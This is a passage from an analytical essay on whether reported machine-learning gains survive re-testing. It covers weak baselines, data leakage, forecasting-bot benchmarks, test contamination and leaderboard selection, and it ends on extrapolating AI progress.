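"Flat" slightly understates the progress on cars, where the 13% gain is well outside the noise. But a different method did best on each dataset, and only one of the 12 newer methods, CosFace, beat the contrastive loss on all three. CosFace came from face recognition, a related field whose losses metric-learning papers had consistently left out.

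A re-test's own choices can also affect its results. Musgrave and colleagues trained on 32 images at a time, and one method, FastAP, did badly. When trained on 256 at a time, it caught up with the other methods on the bird data.

### Fluid equations

Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as the speed and pressure of air change over space and time. A standard solver usually divides space into a grid and steps forward through time. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Machine-learning solvers are typically networks trained on a standard solver's output to produce an acceptable answer in less time.

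This makes it easy to report a false gain. Suppose a network gives an answer with 1% error in 0.1 seconds, while the solver that produced its training data takes 100 seconds and has 0.01% error. The network looks 1,000 times faster. But on a coarser grid, the same solver might reach 1% error in 0.7 seconds, which makes the network only seven times faster.

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) judge comparisons between machine learning and standard solvers by two rules. A comparison should hold either accuracy or running time equal, and the standard solver should be efficient for the equation. They found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver on a fluid-related equation. Sixty (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 passed. The papers that passed tended to report smaller gains.

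They also re-ran ten of the papers with stronger baselines, and the standard solver did better in seven cases. The speedup in the most cited of the 76 papers fell from 1,000 times to seven times. The method in the second most cited went from 24 times faster than the standard solver to ten times slower. The ten were mostly well-known papers on simple geometries, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field.

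McGreivy and Hakim also looked for evidence of unreported failures. They took a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular family of methods known in the field to solve partial differential equations more slowly than standard solvers. Five of the abstracts (8%) compared speed or cost with a standard solver, against 61 of the 76 (80%) from papers that claimed to beat one. This suggests that researchers tend to mention speed when their method is faster and leave it out when it is slower.

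Comparisons over the following two years were more careful. *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025) reports that a widely used network, the Fourier neural operator, generalises less well than a numerical solver. In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) plotted error against running time for a modified version of that network and for a solver suited to each problem. They tested flow through porous ground, swirling two-dimensional flow and air pressure on a car's surface. On all three problems, the network was substantially faster at low to moderate accuracy, but the solver did better at high accuracy.

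They deliberately left out the cost of training. Their cost model shows when that is fair. If a network needs $C_{\text{data}}$ to produce training examples and $C_{\text{train}}$ to train, it saves time overall only when the number of problems $N$ satisfies

$$N > \frac{C_{\text{data}}+C_{\text{train}}}{C_{\text{solver}}-C_{\text{infer}}}$$

where $C_{\text{solver}}$ and $C_{\text{infer}}$ are the costs of one answer from the solver and from the network. Say the solver takes 100 seconds and the network one second, and that the network needed 1,000 solver runs as training data plus another 100,000 seconds of training. It then breaks even after about 2,020 problems. A car maker that screens thousands of body shapes would pass that point, and an engineer with one bridge to check would not.

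### Leaks across the sciences

Weak baselines were the main fault in the fields covered so far, but in sciences that use machine learning as a tool, the best-documented fault is leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields that together found leakage in 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

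These totals count papers with a leak, but a leak may change a result a lot or hardly at all. To see how leaks affect conclusions, Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint corrected the errors in one subject, civil-war prediction. A search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, tested on separate data, and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 had leaks, and these were the only four that claimed complex models such as random forests beat logistic regression, a simple statistical method that political scientists have used for decades.

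Three of the four leaks involved missing values, which are common in data on poor or war-torn countries. In one paper, researchers filled the gaps with estimates based on the training and test data together, so information about the test years reached the model. Two later papers reused a dataset with gaps filled this way. The fourth paper's models used variables that were close stand-ins for civil war itself.

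After the researchers fixed the leaks, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the probability that a model rates a random case of war as riskier than a random case of peace. The leaks had also helped logistic regression, but evidently less, perhaps because flexible models can make more use of leaked information.

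These errors were visible only in the code, not in the papers. The test data were also limited. One of the other papers reported an AUC of 0.85, with a plausible range of 0.66 to 0.95, from a test period with only 11 outbreaks of war.

The two researchers responded with a form on which modellers must argue that there is no leak. Later, 19 researchers agreed on a longer checklist, Princeton University's *REFORMS*.

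### Where the gains held

#### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, a competition called CASP has tested computer predictions of these shapes. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out but not yet published. Entrants receive only the amino acid sequences, and independent assessors score their predictions.

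In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable to laboratory results. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entrant. On the hardest proteins, its median score was 87, up from a best of just under 60 two years earlier.

AlphaFold 2 competed against the best teams in the world, not weak baselines, and each team ran its own method on the same proteins at the same time. By the next round, in 2022, most of the leading entrants had built on AlphaFold 2. It was less reliable for flexible regions and for groups of proteins that bind together, so calling the problem "solved" was too strong, but the gain was never in serious doubt.

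#### Weather

McGreivy and Hakim left weather out of their review, and results there have been quite different. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its model GraphCast beat the best conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. That forecast came from the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which was widely regarded as the world's best. Although the centre had reason to defend its model, it tested the new models, built one of its own and put it into daily operation alongside the physics-based model in February 2025. It reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones.

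Machine learning did better here than in the previous re-tests, even though air obeys much the same equations as the fluids in them, probably because the target was different. In most of the fluid papers, a standard solver produced the "correct" answers, so a network could be faster than the solver but could hardly be more accurate. Weather models are scored against the actual weather. Physics-based forecasts contain rough approximations, especially for clouds, and a network trained on four decades of past weather can learn to avoid some of the resulting errors.

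However, the early networks started each forecast from an estimate of current conditions produced by a physics-based system, so they could not have replaced that system. Networks trained to minimise squared error also tend to smooth their forecasts, because predicting a storm in slightly the wrong place gives a larger error than predicting no storm. Smooth forecasts score well on average but understate the strongest winds.

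#### Image classification

For years, researchers compared models on the same public test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although textbooks warn against reusing test data this way. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, examined whether this had inflated reported accuracy. They built new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller collection, CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

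When image classifiers were re-tested on new images, their accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the reported gains of one model over another survived in full. The models stayed in nearly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

Recht's team attributed the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images, not to years of tuning models to the old ones. Other researchers later traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the team had selected its new images, which makes the old scores look even more reliable.

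#### Kaggle contests

Kaggle contests show teams their scores on one part of the test data. The organisers use a second part only once, to decide the final ranking. If teams were tuning their models to the first part, their scores would drop on the second. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two sets of scores across 112 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

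This is good news for contests, but it doesn't clear the metric-learning papers, which reported the best score on the same data used to select it, with no second part held back as a check. Together with the ImageNet result, though, it suggests that reusing a public test set usually does less harm than a weak baseline or a data leak.

### Why the shares cannot be averaged

It is tempting to pool these results into one survival rate, but the number would mean very little.

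Critics tend to re-test fields where they expect problems, and they rarely publish papers about fields whose results hold up. Yang and colleagues began with an essay in which one of them, Jimmy Lin, accused neural search papers of using weak baselines. Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that had found errors, so it is unsurprising that all 22 had found data leakage. They describe their total as a lower bound, not a sample.

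The survival rate also depends on which papers are counted. In the 2019 recommender study, one paper's gain survived, which is 6% of all 18 papers or 14% of the seven that could be re-run. The 6% figure counts missing code as failure, and the 14% figure applies to all 18 only if papers with and without code are alike. For fluid equations, 14 of 76 papers (18%) used a fair baseline, while three of the ten re-run papers (30%) kept some gain. The 2019 and 2021 recommender studies overlap, so adding them up would count some papers twice.

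Only 20 of the 41 entries on Princeton University's list give the number of papers reviewed. In those 20, reviewers found leaks in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. The share ranges from 15% in one review of brain-imaging studies to 100% in two small reviews. A single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 560, and without it the overall share falls to 48%.

The number of papers counted as affected can differ even for the same review. The 2022 preprint listed all 62 papers in a radiology review as affected, but the later list has 16.

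The counts are still useful within a field. Judging by the counts for recommenders, a tuned simple method will probably match a new neural recommender that is reported to beat its rivals by 5%. Those counts are not a good reason to expect the same of a new weather model.

### What the fields with lasting gains had in common

The size of a gain is by itself a poor guide to whether it is real. AlphaFold 2's very large lead was real, but in fluid simulation the largest gains were the least trustworthy, because bad comparisons tend to produce 1,000-fold speed-ups. A large gain is convincing when the competing teams are strong and run their own methods, as in CASP.

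Blind tests clearly help, but they need to be repeated. TREC's original contests were blind, and the entries were so good that later papers struggled to beat them. Problems began when researchers spent the following decade working on the old collections with the answers available. By contrast, CASP uses new proteins every two years, and weather forecasters face a new test every day.

A mature method is a useful baseline only if the people making the comparison know how to use it. Solvers for fluid equations are mature, but McGreivy and Hakim partly blame weak baselines on machine-learning researchers who didn't know which solver to pick. In weather forecasting, the owners of the established method ran the comparison themselves. In recommender systems, good older methods existed, but most authors had forgotten them.

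The fluid researchers recommend that funders pay domain scientists to set challenge problems for machine-learning teams, modeled on CASP. Each problem should be unsolved or very tedious by standard methods, the answer must be checkable, and the field must agree that a solution would be worth having. This would eliminate weak baselines, since each problem would have either a standard baseline or none. It wouldn't help with most of the papers in the table, which claim slight improvements on solved problems.

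The amount of data matters too. AlphaFold 2 could learn from well over 100,000 known structures, and the weather models from decades of global records. The 2004 search collection has 249 queries, and the civil-war paper had 11 wars to test on. In forecasting, networks have likewise done badly when trained on single short series and well when trained on thousands of related ones.

A failed re-test reflects the data available at the time, and more data may come later. Yang and colleagues tested neural search models that learned mostly from those 249 queries, and left open whether more data would help. Within months, researchers were adapting transformers pretrained on huge amounts of ordinary text, and search improved markedly. According to Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, Lin acknowledged the progress on some search tasks but said it was still not rare for papers to compare neural methods only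 with weak baselines.

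## Checking language-model scores on questions written after training

Language models train on much of the public web, so a model may have already seen an old test question and its answer. ForecastBench and the AI tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoid this problem by asking models about future events and comparing their forecasts with those of skilled people. In 2024 a research group announced that its bot forecast as well as a crowd, but tests on new questions did not support the claim. By the summer of 2026 the best AI systems were about level with top human forecasters in both tournaments, though the evidence from ForecastBench is weaker than it looks. Scores on ordinary benchmarks with fixed questions have proved reliable in some cases and not in others.

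### Scoring a probability

In spring 2026, Metaculus asked whether Anthropic, an AI company, would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May. The answer turned out to be yes. The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score:

$$(p-y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes", and $y$ is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. If the answer is yes, a forecast of 70% scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$, one of 50% scores 0.25, and one of 20% scores 0.64. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25.

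Honest forecasts do best on average. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance. A forecaster who says 70% can expect $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$, while one who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.25. In general, if the true chance is $b$, the expected score is

$$b(1-b)+(p-b)^2$$

The forecaster can reduce only the second term. The first depends on the question: it is 0.25 for a coin toss but 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. An average Brier score of 0.10 can therefore be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones, so two scores are directly comparable only if they come from the same questions.

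Even when forecasters answer the same questions, the average score favours some skills over others. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 50 toss-ups and 50 rare events. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the toss-ups averages about 0.125. Another, who has no special knowledge of the rare events but averages 0.15 on the toss-ups, wins with a lower overall average of about 0.10.

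### The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. It consists of instructions for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The bot takes a question, searches for news articles, summarises the facts, weighs reasons for and against, and gives a probability.

*Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports a back-test, a test on past events in which the forecaster should see only what people knew beforehand. The team took 177 questions from Metaculus and limited the bot's search to articles from before a set date. The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, against 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. Crowds usually forecast better than nearly all of their members, so the team described the bot as superhuman for matching the crowd.

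The lead is about one question in 177, well inside the team's margin of 1.4 points. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it counts only whether a forecast is on the right side of 50%, so a forecast of 51% scores the same as one of 99%.

Critics then found two ways the outcomes could have leaked to the bot. First, the team had assumed that GPT-4o had no information from after October 2023, but the model had information about Mike Johnson becoming speaker of the US House of Representatives late that month, which was the subject of one of the Metaculus questions. Second, the bot used search. Commenters in *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a 2024 discussion on LessWrong, pointed out that search engines date pages unreliably, and that even a correctly dated article may have current headlines in its sidebar. The team replied that it had screened out leaks more carefully than the critics assumed.

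The comparison was also unequal, a recurring problem with neural forecasters. According to FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, the bot beat the crowd only after the team adjusted the bot's probabilities, and nobody adjusted the crowd's. Such an adjustment might turn every 70% into 78% and every 30% into 22%, which helps a forecaster whose probabilities are usually too close to 50%. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and declared the conflict of interest.

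Danny Halawi, who led an earlier paper on AI forecasting, ran the team's code on 324 other questions that opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141, where lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The crowd therefore improved on that baseline by 0.109 and the bot by 0.055, about half as much. One commenter found the re-test so damning that they wanted someone else to check it too, which is a fair request, but the results don't support the idea that the bot matches the crowd.

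#### How much a leaky search can add

Two years later, *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return later information. The researchers searched Google for each forecasting question, using its filter for pages published before a given date. For 71% of the questions, at least one result contained relevant later information, and for 41% at least one result revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

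They then had a language model forecast with and without the leaked pages. Its Brier score was 0.10 with them, which looked world-class, and 0.24 without them, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The leak therefore accounted for 0.14 of the model's apparent 0.15 gain over that baseline. This was one model and one set of questions, and a better forecaster would have kept more of its gain.

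### Other ways a back-test misleads

Paleka and colleagues describe other problems besides date filters. One is that a forecaster can sometimes deduce the answer to a question just from knowing that it has already resolved. In 2021, for example, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 and that the question has resolved can deduce that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for similar reasons.

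Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports can also give away the answer, because newspapers report what happened far more than what didn't. One dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. Even weak classifiers got over 80% of that dataset's yes/no questions right.

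Search results can leak information about later events even when every page is dated correctly, because search engines rank old pages using current data about what is relevant. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which the pandemic made famous a year later. Filtering out misdated articles does not fix this. A search tool that ignored modern associations would, but it would probably find worse articles.

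A model's official knowledge cut-off isn't a reliable boundary either, so the safe boundary is its release date. GPT-4o gave no date for the 2023 meeting between presidents Biden and Xi until the researchers told it that its knowledge ran to November 2023, and then it gave the right one. The researchers concede that it may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a November meeting in advance.

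Forecasters also have an incentive to gamble. Suppose 100 questions all depend on who wins a toss-up election. An honest forecaster answers 50% on every question and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question with certainty, scoring 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The gambler does far worse on average, but if ten gamblers enter, one of them will very likely come top. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether language models do this, but a leaderboard with hundreds of entries will reward gambling by accident either way.

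They also haven't shown that fixing these faults would weaken any particular published claim. Some faults, such as questions with obvious answers, help every model and may not change the ranking. These faults matter more when models are compared with people, who made their forecasts before the event.

Small samples are another problem. FutureSearch criticised a 2024 paper that declared a group of language models equal to a human crowd on 31 questions. The paper counted two forecasters as equal if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The crowd scored 0.19, so always answering 50%, which scores 0.25, would also have counted as equal to the crowd. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that in a 50-question tournament, a forecaster whose probabilities contain a lot of random noise would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

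A year after FiveThirtyNine, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) made a more careful claim of parity. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of 11 analyses, gives the system's Brier score as 0.108, against 0.111 for the median of a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The paper estimates that 1.65% of search results contained leaks. But this comparison was again a back-test, and the live test had only 64 questions, too few by the paper's own account to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

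### ForecastBench

Asking questions before anyone knows the answers prevents all of these leaks. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,000 questions that a program generates and regularly replaces. None of the questions has a known answer when a model submits its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs the benchmark.

The benchmark is designed to draw half its questions from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or estimate their probability. These "market" questions usually need judgement about one-off events. The "dataset" questions are templates filled in with public data, such as whether a share price or a count of violent incidents will rise by a given date. They resemble the tasks of the M competitions recast as yes/no questions, so a classical forecast would be a natural baseline.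 Paleka and colleagues reprint a tally of 6,402 questions, of which 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts.

In the first round, in 2024, superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. They haven't taken part since, and the newest models have answered none of those 200 questions, so the institute adjusts every Brier score for question difficulty.

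On that adjusted scale, the gap between language models and superforecasters has shrunk steadily. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives scores of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, and 0.102 for a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 a year later. The superforecasters' lead nearly halved over that period, from 0.032 to 0.017, which puts their score at 0.085. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

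Parity came a little earlier than that. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was Cassi AI's, which breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the observed one 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

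A test can fail to find a difference that exists, and those last figures slightly favor the superforecasters. Their median still ranked first overall early that month, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by Lightning Rod, a company that sells AI forecasting.

#### Two objections to the parity result

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious stake in the answer, but its complaints are reasonable. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human score dates from 2024 and that the adjustment for difficulty gets less reliable every month. The institute lists this among its own caveats and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

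Early leads can also fade as more questions resolve. ForecastBench ranks systems on a preliminary board after about ten days and on a tournament board after 50. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on the preliminary board in March 2026, but three had fallen below it by April. On market questions that spring, the superforecasters scored about 0.039 and the best AI 0.059, so the AI's error was about 50% larger. In July, Cassi's system became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

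The more awkward objection is that a system can score well on market questions by repeating the current market price, which ForecastBench gives to entrants. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous post that links to its code, Dominus (2026) compared all 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026 with the price they had received. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

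So the two competitors may be "level" partly because neither strays far from the market. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues had suggested openly giving every forecaster the crowd's forecast and scoring them on how much they improve on it.

The dataset questions have no market price to copy, so matching the superforecasters on them is better evidence of forecasting skill. AI systems did so in May 2026, and by July 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board. The institute points out that these questions also suit machines best, because they reward looking up a lot of data and calculating how often something has happened before.

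### Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus avoids both the frozen baseline and the copying. Every few months it runs a tournament for AI bots, now called FutureEval, and ten professional forecasters answer a random sample of the same questions in the same season. Metaculus picks these "Pros" for their forecasting records on the site.

In spring 2026, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covered 173 bots and 297 scored questions on subjects from elections to petrol prices. Metaculus posted a new question every two hours and closed it after 90 minutes, so the bots had to work alone. The Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions and had three days for each. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts.

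To compare bots with Pros, Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and the ten Pros into another, usually by taking the median forecast. It chooses the ten bots by their scores on questions that the Pros did not answer. Choosing them by their scores on the comparison questions would have inflated the bot team's results, much as picking entries in hindsight would have inflated the teams' results in M5.

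The head-to-head score for a question is $100 \ln(b/p)$, where $b$ and $p$ are the probabilities the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. The score is zero when the two probabilities are equal. For example, when the bots give an event 60% and the Pros give it 80%, the bots score $100 \ln(0.6/0.8) = -29$ if it happens and $100 \ln(0.4/0.2) = +69$ if it doesn't.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% range |
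|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

(The last range is an estimate from the published p-value of 0.935.)

The first row covers the season in which the Center for AI Safety made its announcement. In that season, a team of the best available bots was clearly behind the Pros on unseen questions. This result doesn't directly contradict the announcement, because the Pros are a tougher opponent than the crowd, but it casts doubt on a claim of superhuman skill.

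The bots made no visible progress for a year after that, and then their gap with the Pros almost vanished. A score of −20 on a yes/no question means that the bots gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the change from spring to summer was too small to be significant. This suggests that the bots reached near-parity in spring and held it on a new set of questions in summer.

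Near-equal scores do not prove that the bots and the Pros forecast equally well. The summer range runs from a modest win for the bots to a modest win for the Pros, and Metaculus warns against reading the spring result as a draw. In the spring, the Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. On the small samples available, the bots did slightly better on numerical questions and slightly worse on the rest.

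People still led when ranked individually. According to Metaculus, Pros would have taken nine of the top ten places in spring. In summer they took six of the ten, including the first four.

The gain is also limited to a small group of bots. When Wilson combined all 274 bots from the summer into one team, the team scored −12, about where the best bots had been in 2024. Better models explain part of the leaders' improvement. The top ten bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey had all used GPT-5.2 or a later version. But the programs around the models now matter more. In mid-2025, a simple bot that Metaculus built, with one search and one prompt, came second out of 96. In spring 2026, its best simple bot came 18th out of 173.

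That distinction explains some of the disagreement over whether AI has matched "the crowd". Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, describes a Metaculus chart of ordinary models given one fixed prompt. As of May, these models were approaching the Community Prediction, which combines all forecasts on the site, but were far below the Pros. The chart excludes the specialised systems, which do better.

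Some AI forecasting systems compete directly with people in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. But de Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company, and concedes that cup results are closer to exhibition matches than strict tests. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thought that AI systems equalled or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised ones. The tournament results are better evidence that AI systems equalled the best people than that they beat them.

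### School maths, rewritten

Most benchmark scores come from fixed sets of questions with known answers, and the best way to check these scores is to write new questions of the same kind. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a set of school-maths word problems that OpenAI published in 2021 and on which nearly every developer reported scores. People wrote about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The researchers matched these to the GSM8K problems on the share that people could solve, the number of steps and the size of the answers. They kept the new problems private so that developers couldn't train on them.

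In the paper's first version, some models scored up to 13 percentage points lower on the new problems. In a revised version, the drop was up to 8 points. Several of the affected models were from Microsoft's Phi family or Mistral's, which consist mostly of smaller models. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lost little or nothing.

The researchers also had evidence that memorization caused the drops in score. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had trained on it. Even so, the models kept most of their scores. Microsoft's Phi-3 fell by nearly 10 points but still solved over 68% of the new problems, roughly seven eighths of its old score.

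This resembles the result on ImageNet, where new images lowered the scores but left the ranking almost intact. However, a small model that seemed to have caught up with a larger one on GSM8K might have done so partly by memorizing test questions, which matters to anyone choosing between them.

### A leaderboard that shows only the best attempt

Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, rates language models from visitors' votes, without an answer key. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Memorising answers won't raise a model's rating much when the questions are new every day, but selective reporting can still inflate it.

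*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Cohere, several universities and other organisations, found that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the one they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from the site's contests, while 83 openly available models together received about 30%. Cohere competes with the companies the paper criticised.

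Suppose that 27 versions of a model are equally good and that chance moves each measured rating by about 10 points either way (one standard deviation). The version with the highest rating will then look about 20 points better than it is, on average. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes against an equal model instead of 50%, which is a small advantage but often larger than the gap between neighbours on the leaderboard. If the versions really differ in quality, picking the best is ordinary product development, and the only harm is that readers don't hear about the other 26.

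The effect can be much larger when a company tunes a version of its model for the voters, as Meta did with Llama 4. An experimental version with a chattier style came second on the leaderboard in April 2025, but the version Meta released came 32nd when the site added it.

The site's operators replied that any developer may submit as many versions as it likes, so nobody is treated unfairly. That answers the complaint about fairness between companies, but not the complaint that readers are comparing one company's best of 27 versions with another's only version.

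### SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix a reported bug in a real open-source program, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI published it in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, with 500 tasks that programmers had vetted. It became the most quoted measure of programming skill, and the top scores rose to about 80% by the end of 2025.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after its staff examined 138 tasks, 27.6% of the total, that an earlier model often failed. At least 59.4% of those tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faults. Typically, the tests rejected a correct repair because it didn't match a detail the task never mentioned. A model that could not honestly pass any of the faulty tasks could score at most about 84%.

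OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. The tasks come from public code, so the answers had been online for years.

Faulty tests lower good models' scores, while memorised repairs raise them. The two faults can combine, because a model that remembers the original repair also knows the unstated details needed to pass the faulty tests. Nobody can calculate a corrected score from the audit, because a model that remembers a repair might well have found it unaided. But the last few points of progress, which companies used to rank their newest models, are the least trustworthy. Unlike in GSM1k, these faults affected the leading models.

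### New problems in mathematics

First Proof, a set of research problems, is a more recent attempt at a general test with unseen questions. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, *Nature*, June 2026) reports that in the latest round the best AI model scored 6 out of 10 on problems it could not have seen before, and fell short of top mathematicians. The result shows that the leading model could make substantial progress on research-level problems without having seen the answers. It can't show how much scores drop on unseen problems, because no older test with matching problems exists for comparison.

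The result was also soon out of date. By August, de Neufville was citing AI systems' solutions to important open problems in mathematics as a reason for a change of view on AI forecasting. Open problems are an unusually clean test because nobody has published an answer that could leak into training data.

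## Using reported benchmark results to forecast AI progress

Forecasters who extrapolated AI benchmarks overestimated progress in 2025 and underestimated it in 2026. If scores are inflated by a constant amount, AI systems reach the predicted level only some months late. If the inflation grows, the delay can run to years.

### Relative gains and absolute results

A claim that method A beats method B by 3% is fragile because it depends on how well someone ran method B. When researchers re-tested such gains in search engines and recommender systems, few held up. An absolute result on an unseen or checkable task avoids this problem because it isn't measured against a baseline.

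On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), so a weak baseline or lucky choice of dataset can't explain the result.

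One proof doesn't give a success rate, though, because it doesn't show how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve. Forecasting is easier with a fixed set of tasks and a count of the failures.

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

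That is a 16-fold rise in about a year, but it can't continue, since two more doublings would take the score past 100%. If the score gained another 39 percentage points in the next year, it would reach 80%. If the odds of success rose another 27-fold, as they did over the past year, the score would reach 95%. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has an even scale, on which one more unit always means the same improvement. This makes phrases like "exponential progress" hard to interpret, and in this example the choice of scale changes the forecast by 15 points.

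Combining small published gains is even worse. If ten papers in a row each report an error 5% below the previous best, the combined error should be 40% below the original ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). On the M3 data, the best deep ensemble of 2022 had an error only 6% below that of Theta, a method from 2000, which is about the gain that one of those ten papers would report. Running the newest method and an old one on the same data is safer because it measures the total gain directly.

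### Constant and growing inflation

Suppose a reported capability $R$ doubles every $T$ months and is always $k$ times too high. The real capability $C$ is then

$$C(t)=\frac{R_0\,2^{t/T}}{k}=R_0\,2^{(t-T\log_2 k)/T}$$

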